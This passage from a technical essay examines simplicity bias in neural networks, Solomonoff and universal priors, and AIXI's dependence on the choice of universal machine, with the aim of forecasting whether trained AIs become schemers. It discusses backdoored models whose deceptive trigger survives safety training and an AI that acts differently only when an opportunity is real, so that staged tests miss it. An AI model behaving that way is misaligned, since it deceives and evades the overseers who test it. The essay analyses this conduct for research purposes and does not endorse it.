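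The guess worked well on most of the maps. There are about 10^33 RNA sequences of 55 letters, and half of them fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. In a model of the body's daily rhythm with 15 adjustable parameters, half of the inputs produce only 2% of the outputs. In both cases the common outputs were simple. The pattern also appeared in models of financial trading and plant growth. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures and deep neural networks among the systems in which researchers have since found it.

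However, the slope a was well below 1. For RNA it was 0.32, so each extra bit of K̃ lowered the ceiling on an output's probability by about a fifth, whereas a slope of 1 would have halved it. The formula also gives only a ceiling, and many simple outputs are rare.

One map showed no preference for simple outputs. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 grid of random plus and minus ones and outputs a 1 wherever the result is not negative, much as a layer of a simple neural network does. More than half of the inputs again led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the others. The map is complex because its grid has 1,024 independent entries, and these entries determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues built the grid from shifted copies of a single row that had a simple pattern, the preference for simple outputs appeared.

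This failure may not extend to neural networks, even though their parameters are also a large grid of irregular numbers. The relevant map takes a setting of the parameters to the function the network computes, and that map is simple because the code that runs a network is short. But there is still no general rule for telling which maps favour simple outputs, as *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* acknowledges.

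### Networks with random parameters

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the map from parameters to functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough for them to record everything it does. Its seven inputs and one output are each 0 or 1, with two layers of 40 artificial neurons between them. The inputs can be set in 2^7 = 128 ways, so a string of 128 bits, one for the output in each case, describes the network's behaviour completely. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings.

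They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had the same probability, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, the counts closely followed a rule in which the function of rank r has probability

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128),

which gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function.

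If the rule holds for all 2^128 functions, the most common is about 10^39 times as likely as the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can measure probabilities only down to about 10^-10. Changing the distribution used to draw the parameters made little difference. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a link between probability and simplicity in a larger image network, but they could examine its outputs on only 1,000 images.

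These networks had not been trained. To draw conclusions about trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the parameter settings that make no errors on the training data. On that assumption, the probability of any function that fits the data is proportional to its probability before training.

### Weakening the bias

A network's preference for simple functions could be a side effect of whatever makes it work well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the preference. They used tanh artificial neurons, whose behaviour becomes chaotic when the initial parameters are large. In a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs, increasing the spread of the initial parameters from 1 to 8 made the preference much weaker.

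Both versions trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and were then tested on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the test. When the target function was simple, the network with the spread of 1 made far fewer errors than the one with the spread of 8. Both did badly on very complex functions.

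Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the network with the weaker preference for simplicity made its simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. If each bit also halves the probability of a function, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what they found with the spread of 1. But if the probability of a function of K bits is proportional to 2^(−0.8K), all the functions of 100 bits together are about a thousand times as likely as all those of 50 bits.

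The exact exponent also matters in the dispute over schemers, because the number of long-term goals cancels out of Hubinger's calculation only if each additional bit halves the probability.

Mingard and colleagues then tested whether training works like Bayes' rule. They estimated the probability that a trained network would have complexity K as

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε)^m,

where P(K) is the probability before training, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the error rate of the most accurate functions with that complexity. The last factor is the chance of fitting the training data. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.1%.

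This estimate uses no information about gradient descent, yet it captured the main features of what gradient descent produced over 1,000 runs, for three target functions and several training set sizes. It is the best evidence in this literature that the prior before training can be used to predict the policy after training. However, Mingard and colleagues recorded each network when it first reached zero errors, and developers often train for longer.

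Similar patterns appeared in networks that classify images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Networks with a wider spread of initial parameters favoured more complex functions and made more errors on new images. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same principle is at work rests on the similarity of the patterns.

### Teaching a network the universal prior

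Developers could also give a network the universal prior through its training data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They repeated three steps:

1. Generate a random program.
2. Run it for a limited time and record what it prints.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it.

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network has to infer from the start of a new sequence what kind of program might be producing it. The best predictor on average is a Bayesian mixture that weights each program by how often it occurs in the training data. If coin flips generate the programs and nothing limits their length or running time, this mixture is Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that networks approach it if they can represent the ideal predictor and training finds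 it, two conditions they call unrealistic.

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers considered other ways of sampling programs, one of which increased the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that the ideal result remains universal as long as the sampling method is computable, gives the start of every program a nonzero probability, and gives stretches of code a probability that shrinks to zero as they get longer.

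One test of how close real networks come to an ideal predictor used a simpler source of data, in which the probability of each symbol depends on a limited number of the preceding ones. This source has an exact Bayesian solution, and the largest networks matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Nobody can make the same comparison with Solomonoff's predictions, because they are uncomputable. On data generated by random programs, larger networks did better than smaller ones, and large networks trained on this data also did well on other tasks.

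*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) interprets the experiment differently. On its account, the network should ideally assign probabilities to the universal machines that might have produced its data, and learn which one did. Like Solomonoff induction, this ideal is uncomputable.

Grau-Moya and colleagues show that a network can learn to favour short programs if its training data do. Human text isn't generated by running random programs, and by the same mathematics a language model would learn to weight sources of text by how often they occur in its data. A source that takes few bits to describe but never appears in the data would get almost no weight. The experiment also concerns how a network predicts sequences, whereas a forecaster wants to know which network training will produce.

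### Small average errors, large rare ones

Real networks only approximate the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much this matters. Let η be the network's average excess loss over the ideal in bits, added up over a whole sequence, and let w be the weight of the source that actually produces the sequence. They prove that the network's total squared error is at most about

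1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The ideal predictor's error grows only with the first term, which is 30 for a source with weight 2^-30. With an average excess of a thousandth of a bit, the second term for the same source is about 1.07 million. But averaged over all sources in proportion to their weights, the extra error is only of the order of η.

The bound can't be much improved. We could change the network so that it guesses at random for the million symbols after an opening that has probability 2^-30 under the mixture. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by at most a million times 2^-30, or about 0.001 bits. The change would be hard to detect from the average loss alone, even though the network would be useless for a million steps on a sequence with that opening.

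A network could match the universal prior almost perfectly on average and still respond to a rare situation in a way that the prior makes very unlikely. Forecasts of an AI with a rare trigger have the same weakness, except that here the failure is in the network's own behaviour. Li and Teng treat the result as a reason to give networks extra training data on important but uncommon tasks, since the error is much smaller for tasks with more weight.

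### Simplicity as room for error

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, can connect a network's parameters to description length without using random programs. It measures how much of the parameter space gives nearly the best possible fit.

For example, consider a model with two parameters between 0 and 1 that predicts a × b × x when the right answer is always 0. It fits perfectly if either parameter is 0. If we pick both at random, the chance that the error, (ab)², is below 0.0001 is about 5.6%. If both parameters had to be near 0, so that the error was a² + b², the chance would be about 0.008%. As we lower the error threshold ε, the first chance shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε and the second in proportion to ε. The exponent of ε, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, is called the *learning coefficient*, written λ.

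In a *regular* model, where the region of good fit is an ellipsoid around one point, λ is half the number of parameters. In a *singular* model it is lower, as in the first case. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this exponent to compression. Someone who describes data with a model must also state its parameters, but only as precisely as the data justify. Stating them takes about λ · log₂ n bits for n data points. For a million data points, that is about 20 bits for the regular two-parameter model and about 10 for the singular one.

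The result gives a precise reason why a network with a trillion parameters might be much simpler than its size suggests. It assumes that n is large and that the model's error varies smoothly (analytically) with its parameters. Watanabe's theorems about learning also describe a Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. Finally, the result measures how long a description of the parameters must be for a given architecture. This differs from the length of the shortest program on a universal machine, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) treats the two as separate notions of simplicity.

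*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) makes programs easier to compare with neural networks by allowing the instructions of a Turing machine to be uncertain. This turns a list of separate programs into a continuous space, like that of a network's parameters. In this space, the exact programs are points where the slope of the model's error is zero, and the shape of the error surface around each point depends on the program's internal structure. The shape can differ between two programs that compute the same function, so a Bayesian learner may prefer one to the other for reasons other than length.

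### Is Solomonoff's ideal useful here?

Sterkenburg doubts that any of this needs Solomonoff's universal prior. Its defenders often call it a gold standard that nobody can reach but that practical methods can approximate by allowing longer programs and more computing time. Sterkenburg replies that every practical method already counts as an approximation, because for any computable predictor, someone can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within suitable limits on program length and computing time. We therefore learn nothing about machine learning from the claim that it is approaching Solomonoff's ideal.

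Even if researchers should still aim for the ideal, it has infinitely many versions, one for each universal machine, and the theory gives no grounds for choosing among them or for judging which approximation is better in the short term. Every computable approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, that of eventually predicting every computable source correctly. Sterkenburg thinks that what remains is the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether all the math was needed to reach it.

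Adding a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help much, because every predictor corresponds to some way of encoding sequences and so favours what is simple in that code. He thinks it's more useful to ask what assumptions a learning method makes and which data suit them.

He applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who suggest exploring links between their results and the optimality of Solomonoff's method. He finds it interesting that some networks behave as if they had a prior resembling a popular compression method, and that this prior suits real data. But he sees little use, or even meaning, in calling it a proxy for a universal prior.

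The objection is stronger against the interpretation of the results than against the measurements. Mingard and colleagues chose their compression method before training the networks, and the result could have gone the other way, as it partly did when they increased the spread of the initial parameters. So they did learn something new about Lempel–Ziv complexity in small networks. The finding may not extend to program length. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a compressor shortens them no better than random digits. Advanced AIs, the systems that matter most here, may do long computations whose results look irregular in the same way, so the two measures could differ most for them.

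The experiments are also very small. Mingard and colleagues could record their network's output for every possible input in 128 bits. A language model that chooses from 65,536 tokens can receive more than four billion prompts of just two tokens, so nobody can list all its responses and compress them.

### When developers change the training

Mingard and colleagues compared two networks that had the same architecture and fit the same training examples without error. The networks differed only in the spread of their initial parameters. In one test with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, the network with a spread of 1 produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while the network with a spread of 8 produced none below about 70.

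A universal prior updated only on the training examples would give the same forecast for both networks, namely that they prefer simple functions. This would be correct for the first network but badly wrong for the second. A forecaster who knew the initial parameters could do better, but would then be relying on knowledge of how training works.

Later stages of training give developers many more ways to change the result. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds to the network's initial bias towards simplicity. Their experiments provide little evidence about these added biases.

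Such changes can also affect deception. In Hubinger's trigger experiments, safety training removed the deceptive reasoning only from the small models. A forecaster with a universal prior could have warned that a hidden trigger might survive the training. But if the safety training never included the trigger, it would not have changed the forecaster's odds between a deceptive policy and a harmless one at any model size, so the forecaster would have had no reason to expect a different result from the small models.

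## How the choice of universal machine changes the prior

Hubinger's million-to-one odds in favour of schemers came from a 20-bit difference between two program lengths, and program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. In the four-program example, swapping two codes raised the probability of B from 1/5 to 4/5. A theorem limits how much the prior can differ between two universal machines, but the limit is much more useful for predictions about a long record than for predictions about situations that have never come up.

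### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can run any other machine from a description, there is a string x, an *interpreter*, that makes U behave like V. Given x followed by any program p, U does whatever V would do with p. Write K_U(s) and K_V(s) for the length of the shortest program for an object s on each machine. If p is V's shortest program for s, then x followed by p produces s on U, so

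K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the length of x. The same argument with an interpreter x′ for U on V gives K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + ℓ(x′). The two lengths therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, however complicated s is. If U runs the programming language LISP and V runs Python, x is a Python interpreter written in LISP. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff with independent discoveries of the theorem, although Solomonoff argued for it only informally.

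The proof requires that U accept V's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix, which not every universal machine does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine for which program number q is written as q ones. This machine can simulate any other, but a program of n bits can take about 2^n ones, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

The theorem has a counterpart for the universal prior. Random input to U starts with x with probability 2^−ℓ(x), and from then on U behaves like V on random input. Therefore

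M_U(y) ≥ 2^−ℓ(x) · M_V(y)

for every sequence y, where M_U and M_V are the priors of the two machines. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) accordingly defines a whole set of Solomonoff priors, which differ only by constant factors.

### What the constant allows

Suppose each machine can simulate the other using a 100-bit interpreter. That is about twelve letters of text, far shorter than a Python interpreter. Switching machines can then change a policy's weight by a factor of up to 2^100. If the switch raises one policy's weight by that factor and lowers another's by the same factor, the odds between the two policies change by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

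The table applies this to the earlier comparison between a steady program and one that behaves the same way until some trigger and then switches. The lengths are invented but consistent with the theorem.

| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Steady program | 500 bits | 600 bits |
| Switching program | 540 bits | 440 bits |
| Odds | 2^40 to 1 for steady | 2^160 to 1 for switching |

The disagreement between priors can grow without limit as the interpreters get longer. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin flips. The string almost certainly has no short program, so its probability on this machine is about 2^-1,000,000. He then defines a new machine that prints the string when its input is 0 and, when the input starts with 1, passes the rest to the old machine. The new machine is still universal because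 it can run every old program with one extra bit, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

The same construction can make any computable policy a one-bit program, including a schemer's. The resulting machine looks rigged because its definition has to include the policy, but the theory treats it like any other universal machine.

Sterkenburg points out that it also matters whether the machines or the record are chosen first. If we fix two machines and then let a record grow, its shortest descriptions on the two machines approach the same number of bits per symbol. But if the record is fixed first, we can choose machines on which the lengths of those descriptions differ by any amount. This second case applies to anyone who has a finite record of an AI's behaviour and has yet to choose a machine.

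### Which disagreements data can settle

The theorem works well for predictions along a growing record. If V's interpreter on U takes 100 bits, a forecaster who uses U loses in total at most 100 bits more than one who uses V, on any record. Over a million steps, that averages 0.0001 bits per step. If a computable source generates the record, both forecasters' probabilities also converge to the true ones with probability 1. (Computable approximations lose this guarantee, which leads to the dilemma in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).) Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

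Convergence covers only the situations in the record, and nothing before the trigger can change the odds between the steady program and the switching program. After a million ordinary steps, the forecaster with machine U still gives odds of 2^40 to 1 that the AI will carry on as before when the trigger comes, and the forecaster with machine V still gives odds of 2^160 to 1 that it won't. They agree about every ordinary step, so their track records wouldn't show which of them to trust.

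People who want to predict an advanced AI are usually in this position. Developers can watch how a system acts in tests, but they most want to know how it will act with powers they have not yet given it. They can check a forecast of that only by granting the powers, and the result may come too late. If the forecast persuades them to withhold the powers, they never find out whether it was right.

### Priors that ruin AIXI

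AIXI has the same problem because it chooses its own data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that make AIXI behave badly no matter how long it learns. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the agent discounts future rewards so that their total is finite. Their priors weight environments, not policies, and are universal in the full sense because every lower semicomputable environment has positive weight.

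The *indifference prior* also assumes that the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, the construction modifies a universal machine so that every program starts with m extra bits. At each step, the machine compares the agent's action with that step's extra bit and passes the environment a 0 if they match and a 1 if they don't. If the agent plays 1, 0, 1 and the extra bits are 1, 1, 0, the environment receives 0, 1, 1. All settings of the extra bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive any of the eight possible three-bit sequences, whatever the agent plays.

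Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't change this, since the extra bits for the steps ahead are still random. But Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent lives longer than the m steps they designed it for.

The *dogmatic prior* works without a fixed lifetime. It can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, the dogma, as long as the dogma's prospects don't become too poor. The construction has three parts:

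1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture of environments, ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Use the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small number.

Suppose the dogma is "do nothing" and ε is 0.01, so ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ. On a scale from 0 to 1, doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.3. If AIXI does anything else, it expects 0 from ν and at most 1 from ξ, for a weighted average of less than 0.01, so it does nothing. While it obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. AIXI could learn that the threat is empty only by disobeying, and it won't do that unless the expected reward for obedience falls to about 0.01 or below.

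A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than acting at random. If AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a suitable prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right. This doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the prior discourages deviation by making the agent expect low rewards later.

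Leike and Hutter prove that any policy for an agent with a finite lifetime is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. A forecast that advanced AIs will act like AIXI therefore implies nothing about what they will do until someone specifies the universal machine that defines the prior.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, the *Gödel prior*, which targets AIXItl. AIXItl follows only programs that it can prove never overrate their own expected reward. Kurt Gödel showed that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The Gödel prior uses this result to ensure that the system can prove anything about the outcomes of only finitely many computations. As a result, AIXItl takes no action. The construction uses the standard axioms of arithmetic but works for any formal system that can't prove its own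 consistency. Like the earlier examples, this prior is over environments, but it disrupts the search over policies.

Contrived priors aren't needed to show that the prior affects behaviour. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran small approximations of AIXI in a 10 × 10 maze with a single source of reward. One agent's hypotheses differed in where the source was. Another agent treated each square separately and gave each a high chance of having its own source. The second agent kept exploring after it had found the only source, and it earned less. (Neither prior was universal.)

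### Intelligence scores

Legg–Hutter intelligence is a policy's expected reward under a universal mixture of environments, so changing the universal machine changes the scores. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a fixed measure if it uses a dogmatic prior. They also show that changing the measure can give a fixed AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action is A, and the measure puts 99.9% of its weight on a single environment. That environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that starts with A and 1 forever to any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

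Similarly, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine, including the policy of doing nothing.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the universal machine, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy does. Suppose a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. At some point the two choose different actions, and there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

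The invariance theorem applies to priors over policies as well as environments. The theorem about dogmatic priors does not carry over to a forecaster who only watches an AI. It depends on an agent avoiding an action because it expects a low reward, whereas the forecaster sees the next observation whatever the forecast. But if developers use the forecast to decide what to test or release, they are in AIXI's position, and a prior that predicts disaster can lead them to avoid the tests or releases that would provide evidence against it.

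### Looking for a natural machine

One way to exclude rigged machines is to require a simple one. Hutter has suggested requiring that it have a short interpreter on some reference machine, and Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short interpreter for the reference machine on the chosen machine. They object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

Their own figures for the bad machines also suggest that requiring short interpreters in both directions would not exclude all of them. Running the reference machine on the indifference machine takes up to m extra bits, so a limit on interpreter length would probably exclude that machine for an agent that lives a million steps. Running it on the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 takes at most seven extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the dogma, but a dogma like "do nothing" is very short.

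Müller looked for a way to define which machines are natural without choosing a reference machine. In his example, an ordinary machine needs a million-bit string to imitate a rigged one, but the rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, then machines that imitate one another at random should rarely end up imitating an unnatural one.

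He made this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it acts as a new machine on the remaining input, and at least one of the two possible bits leaves a machine that is still universal. The walk moves to that machine, or to one chosen by a coin flip if both are universal, and repeats. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares would give each machine a natural weight. Averaging the machines' priors with these weights would then give a single prior without anyone having to choose a machine.

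The walk doesn't settle into a fixed distribution over machines. Müller constructs an infinite sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, ..., in which Mᵢ reads i bits, then becomes an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros and Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. The chances of moving to the next machine are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.29. A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least about a 29% chance of following the sequence forever. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

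Some smaller sets of machines do give fixed shares. For example, Müller considers machines that all reset to the same universal machine whenever a certain string appears in their input. But someone has to choose that string and that machine, and the shares depend on the choice.

He also gives a more general reason for the failure. For any computable rule that renames outputs, such as swapping every 0 and 1, each machine has a variant that does the same computation and then renames the result. If a set of machines contains all these variants, the walk is symmetric among them, so an output has the same probability as every output that the rules can turn it into. There are infinitely many such outputs, so they can't all have the same positive probability. If a set leaves out some of the variants, renaming its machines' outputs gives another set that is an equally good candidate.

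For this reason, Müller thinks that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. He proves this for his own method and argues for it in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for describing other machines, and that it's easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is. This may be so, but the same objects can have several reasonable codes, and Müller's argument gives no mathematical ground for preferring one.

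### Putting knowledge into the machine

The argument doesn't rule out choosing a machine on non-mathematical grounds. Someone who knows how developers train AIs could choose a machine on which the policies that training tends to produce have short programs. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. In Aslanides's maze, for instance, one agent preferred simple hypotheses, where "simple" meant that the reward was close to the starting point. This bias helps the agent if designers put rewards near the start and misleads it otherwise.

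Such knowledge is easy to add. Leike and Hutter show that a universal mixture stays universal if it is averaged with any single hypothesis from its class, and the same algebra works for policies. Suppose ρ is the best available forecast of an AI's behaviour, based on its training, and a mixture gives half its weight to ρ and half to the universal prior. By the loss bound, the mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than ρ's, and it can be far lower if ρ is badly wrong about the record. In situations that nobody has observed, however, much of the mixture's forecast may come from ρ, and its quality then depends on how well the people who built ρ understand training. The dogmatic prior is constructed by the same averaging, but with a threat in place of ρ.

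Another response is to accept that the prior is subjective. On this view, a universal machine encodes what its user already believes, and we should expect a concept to be simpler in some languages than in others. A dogmatic AIXI that refuses to explore is then acting sensibly, given its belief that exploring would be a catastrophe. Its beliefs can also be corrected, because AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Someone can supply a suitable history of actions and percepts instead of waiting for it to experiment.

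This is a fair defence of AIXI as a model of rational choice, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the prior is objective. The remedy also needs a teacher who has the missing data. Without one, the agent can instead explore more than is optimal under the prior. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration and whose average performance approaches the best possible, whichever universal machine is used. To do this, it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the standard by entering a trap where no action makes any difference.

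Developers can stage the trigger in a test, but a capable AI may notice that the opportunity isn't real, and a program that switches its behavior only for real opportunities would pass. Two forecasters using different universal machines could then agree about the outcome of every test and still make opposite predictions about what the AI would do with a real opportunity.

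## What uncomputability rules out and what computable versions give up

Two forecasters who use different universal machines may disagree about what an AI will do with a real opportunity, and no algorithm can calculate the exact probability that either forecaster's prior gives. An algorithm can approach some of these probabilities. Computable substitutes for the universal prior also exist, but each gives up part of what made that prior attractive.

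### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg proves Putnam's claim in a few lines.

Every computable predictor of bits fails on some computable sequence. Given a predictor p, we can build such a sequence one bit at a time by calculating p's probabilities for 0 and 1 and choosing a bit that p gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. This procedure is an algorithm, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the right ones, and its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

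For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n bits. Suppose each bit in a sequence is whichever value the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 1. At the start, 0 and 1 each have a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0. The probabilities are now equal again, so the third bit is 1, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule can't learn it because it only counts ones and zeros. A more sophisticated predictor would learn this sequence but fail on a different one.

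The same construction gives a policy that defeats any computable forecaster. The agent runs the forecaster's program on its own history and takes an action to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. The agent's program needs to be only slightly longer than the forecaster's, so for any computable forecaster, some policies it can't learn are about as simple as the forecaster itself.

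Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) derives this from dominance, which implies that for each computable sequence, the universal prior gives the first t bits at least some fixed probability w > 0, however large t is. If the prior were computable, we could compute a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The prior would then give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^-t, which eventually falls below w. If w is 2^-100, this happens at step 101.

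### Estimates that rise and estimates that wander

The universal prior is uncomputable, but it is lower semicomputable, which means an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^-n to its estimate whenever a program of n bits finishes printing the record.

A forecast is harder to approximate because it is the ratio of two probabilities, that of the record followed by action A and that of the record alone. An algorithm can approach both probabilities from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall as it runs. In this invented example, three programs turn out to reproduce an AI's record, and each then prints a next action.

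| Program found | Total weight for the record | Weight for the record followed by A | Estimated probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits, then A | 1/64 | 1/64 | 100% |
| 4 bits, then B | 5/64 | 1/64 | 20% |
| 3 bits, then A | 13/64 | 9/64 | 69% |

Suppose programs with a combined weight of 16/64 are still running. If all of them reproduce the record and continue with B, the true probability of A is 9/29, or 31%. If they all continue with A, it is 25/29, or 86%. Many of these programs may run forever without printing anything more, and if all of them do, the forecast of 69% is already correct. But no algorithm can identify all the programs that will never finish, so the forecaster may never narrow the range.

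The forecast is therefore only limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to it, but there is no general way to tell when they are close. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach the forecasts from below either. If one could, it would confirm after finitely many steps that a forecast exceeds 1/2 whenever it does. We could then build a sequence by adding ones until the algorithm confirms that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, adding a 0, and repeating. Each run of ones must end, because the predictor is assumed to learn every computable sequence, including one that continues with ones forever. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many zeros, each of which the predictor gave a probability below 1/2. The predictor therefore never converges on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption.

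One might accept limit-computable predictors as good enough and look for one that does as well as any of them. But Putnam's original argument rules this out too, if the sequence can use an oracle that solves the halting problem. Sterkenburg points out that the same happens at every higher level of computability. (Reflective oracles, which answer some questions at random, are a different kind of device.)

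Someone can run an approximation for an hour and read off a forecast, but they have to decide when to stop. If they use a computable stopping rule, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule describes how they decide, Sterkenburg argues that it is misleading to say the ideal is still within effective reach.

Excluding programs that hang makes the prior harder to compute. A forecaster might want to exclude them because an AI that has stopped acting usually isn't the concern. But no algorithm can confirm in general that a program will keep printing forever, only that it has printed something so far. Leike and Hutter show that, for at least one universal machine, the prior that counts only programs with infinite output isn't even limit-computable.

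### Exact and near-optimal agents

An agent has to compare the expected rewards of its actions as well as predict, and exact comparisons can be very hard. Suppose an algorithm's estimates for actions A and B are both 0.5 to a thousand decimal places. The true expected rewards may differ at the next place, or they may be equal, in which case either action is fine but the agent can never confirm the tie by computing further.

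Leike and Hutter therefore also consider *ε-optimal* agents, whose expected reward is within a small ε of the best possible. Such an agent only needs to estimate each action's expected reward to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. Their results use the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how far they are from computable. Δ₁ means computable, Δ₂ means limit-computable, and Δ₃ means limit-computable with the help of an oracle for the halting problem. A Σ₁-hard problem is at least as hard as the halting problem. A Π₂-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, and is never limit-computable.

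| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, which knows its computable environment | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AINU, which knows its lower semicomputable environment | Δ₃, Π₂-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI | Δ₃, Σ₁-hard | Δ₂, Σ₁-hard |
| Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| BayesExp | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI under an older definition | Δ₄, Π₂-hard | Δ₃, Π₂-hard |

The results for agents that maximise reward rest on the same assumptions as Leike and Hutter's theorems about bad priors. They also require a discount that an algorithm can approximate from below, and the results for AIMU require a fully computable one. The results for entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents, which try to learn about the environment instead of collecting reward, hold only for finite horizons. The hardness results for AINU are for specially constructed environments, and those for AIXI are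 for specially constructed universal machines.

One of these constructions shows why even an approximate AIXI is uncomputable on some machines. The agent can take action A, which gives a reward of 1/2 at every step from then on, or action B, which gives a reward of 1 at every step if a particular program halts. If the program never halts, the environment stops producing percepts, so B gives nothing. Leike and Hutter give this environment enough weight that the better action's value is always higher by at least 1/8. Any agent within 1/9 of optimal must therefore choose the better action, so computing its choices would solve the halting problem.

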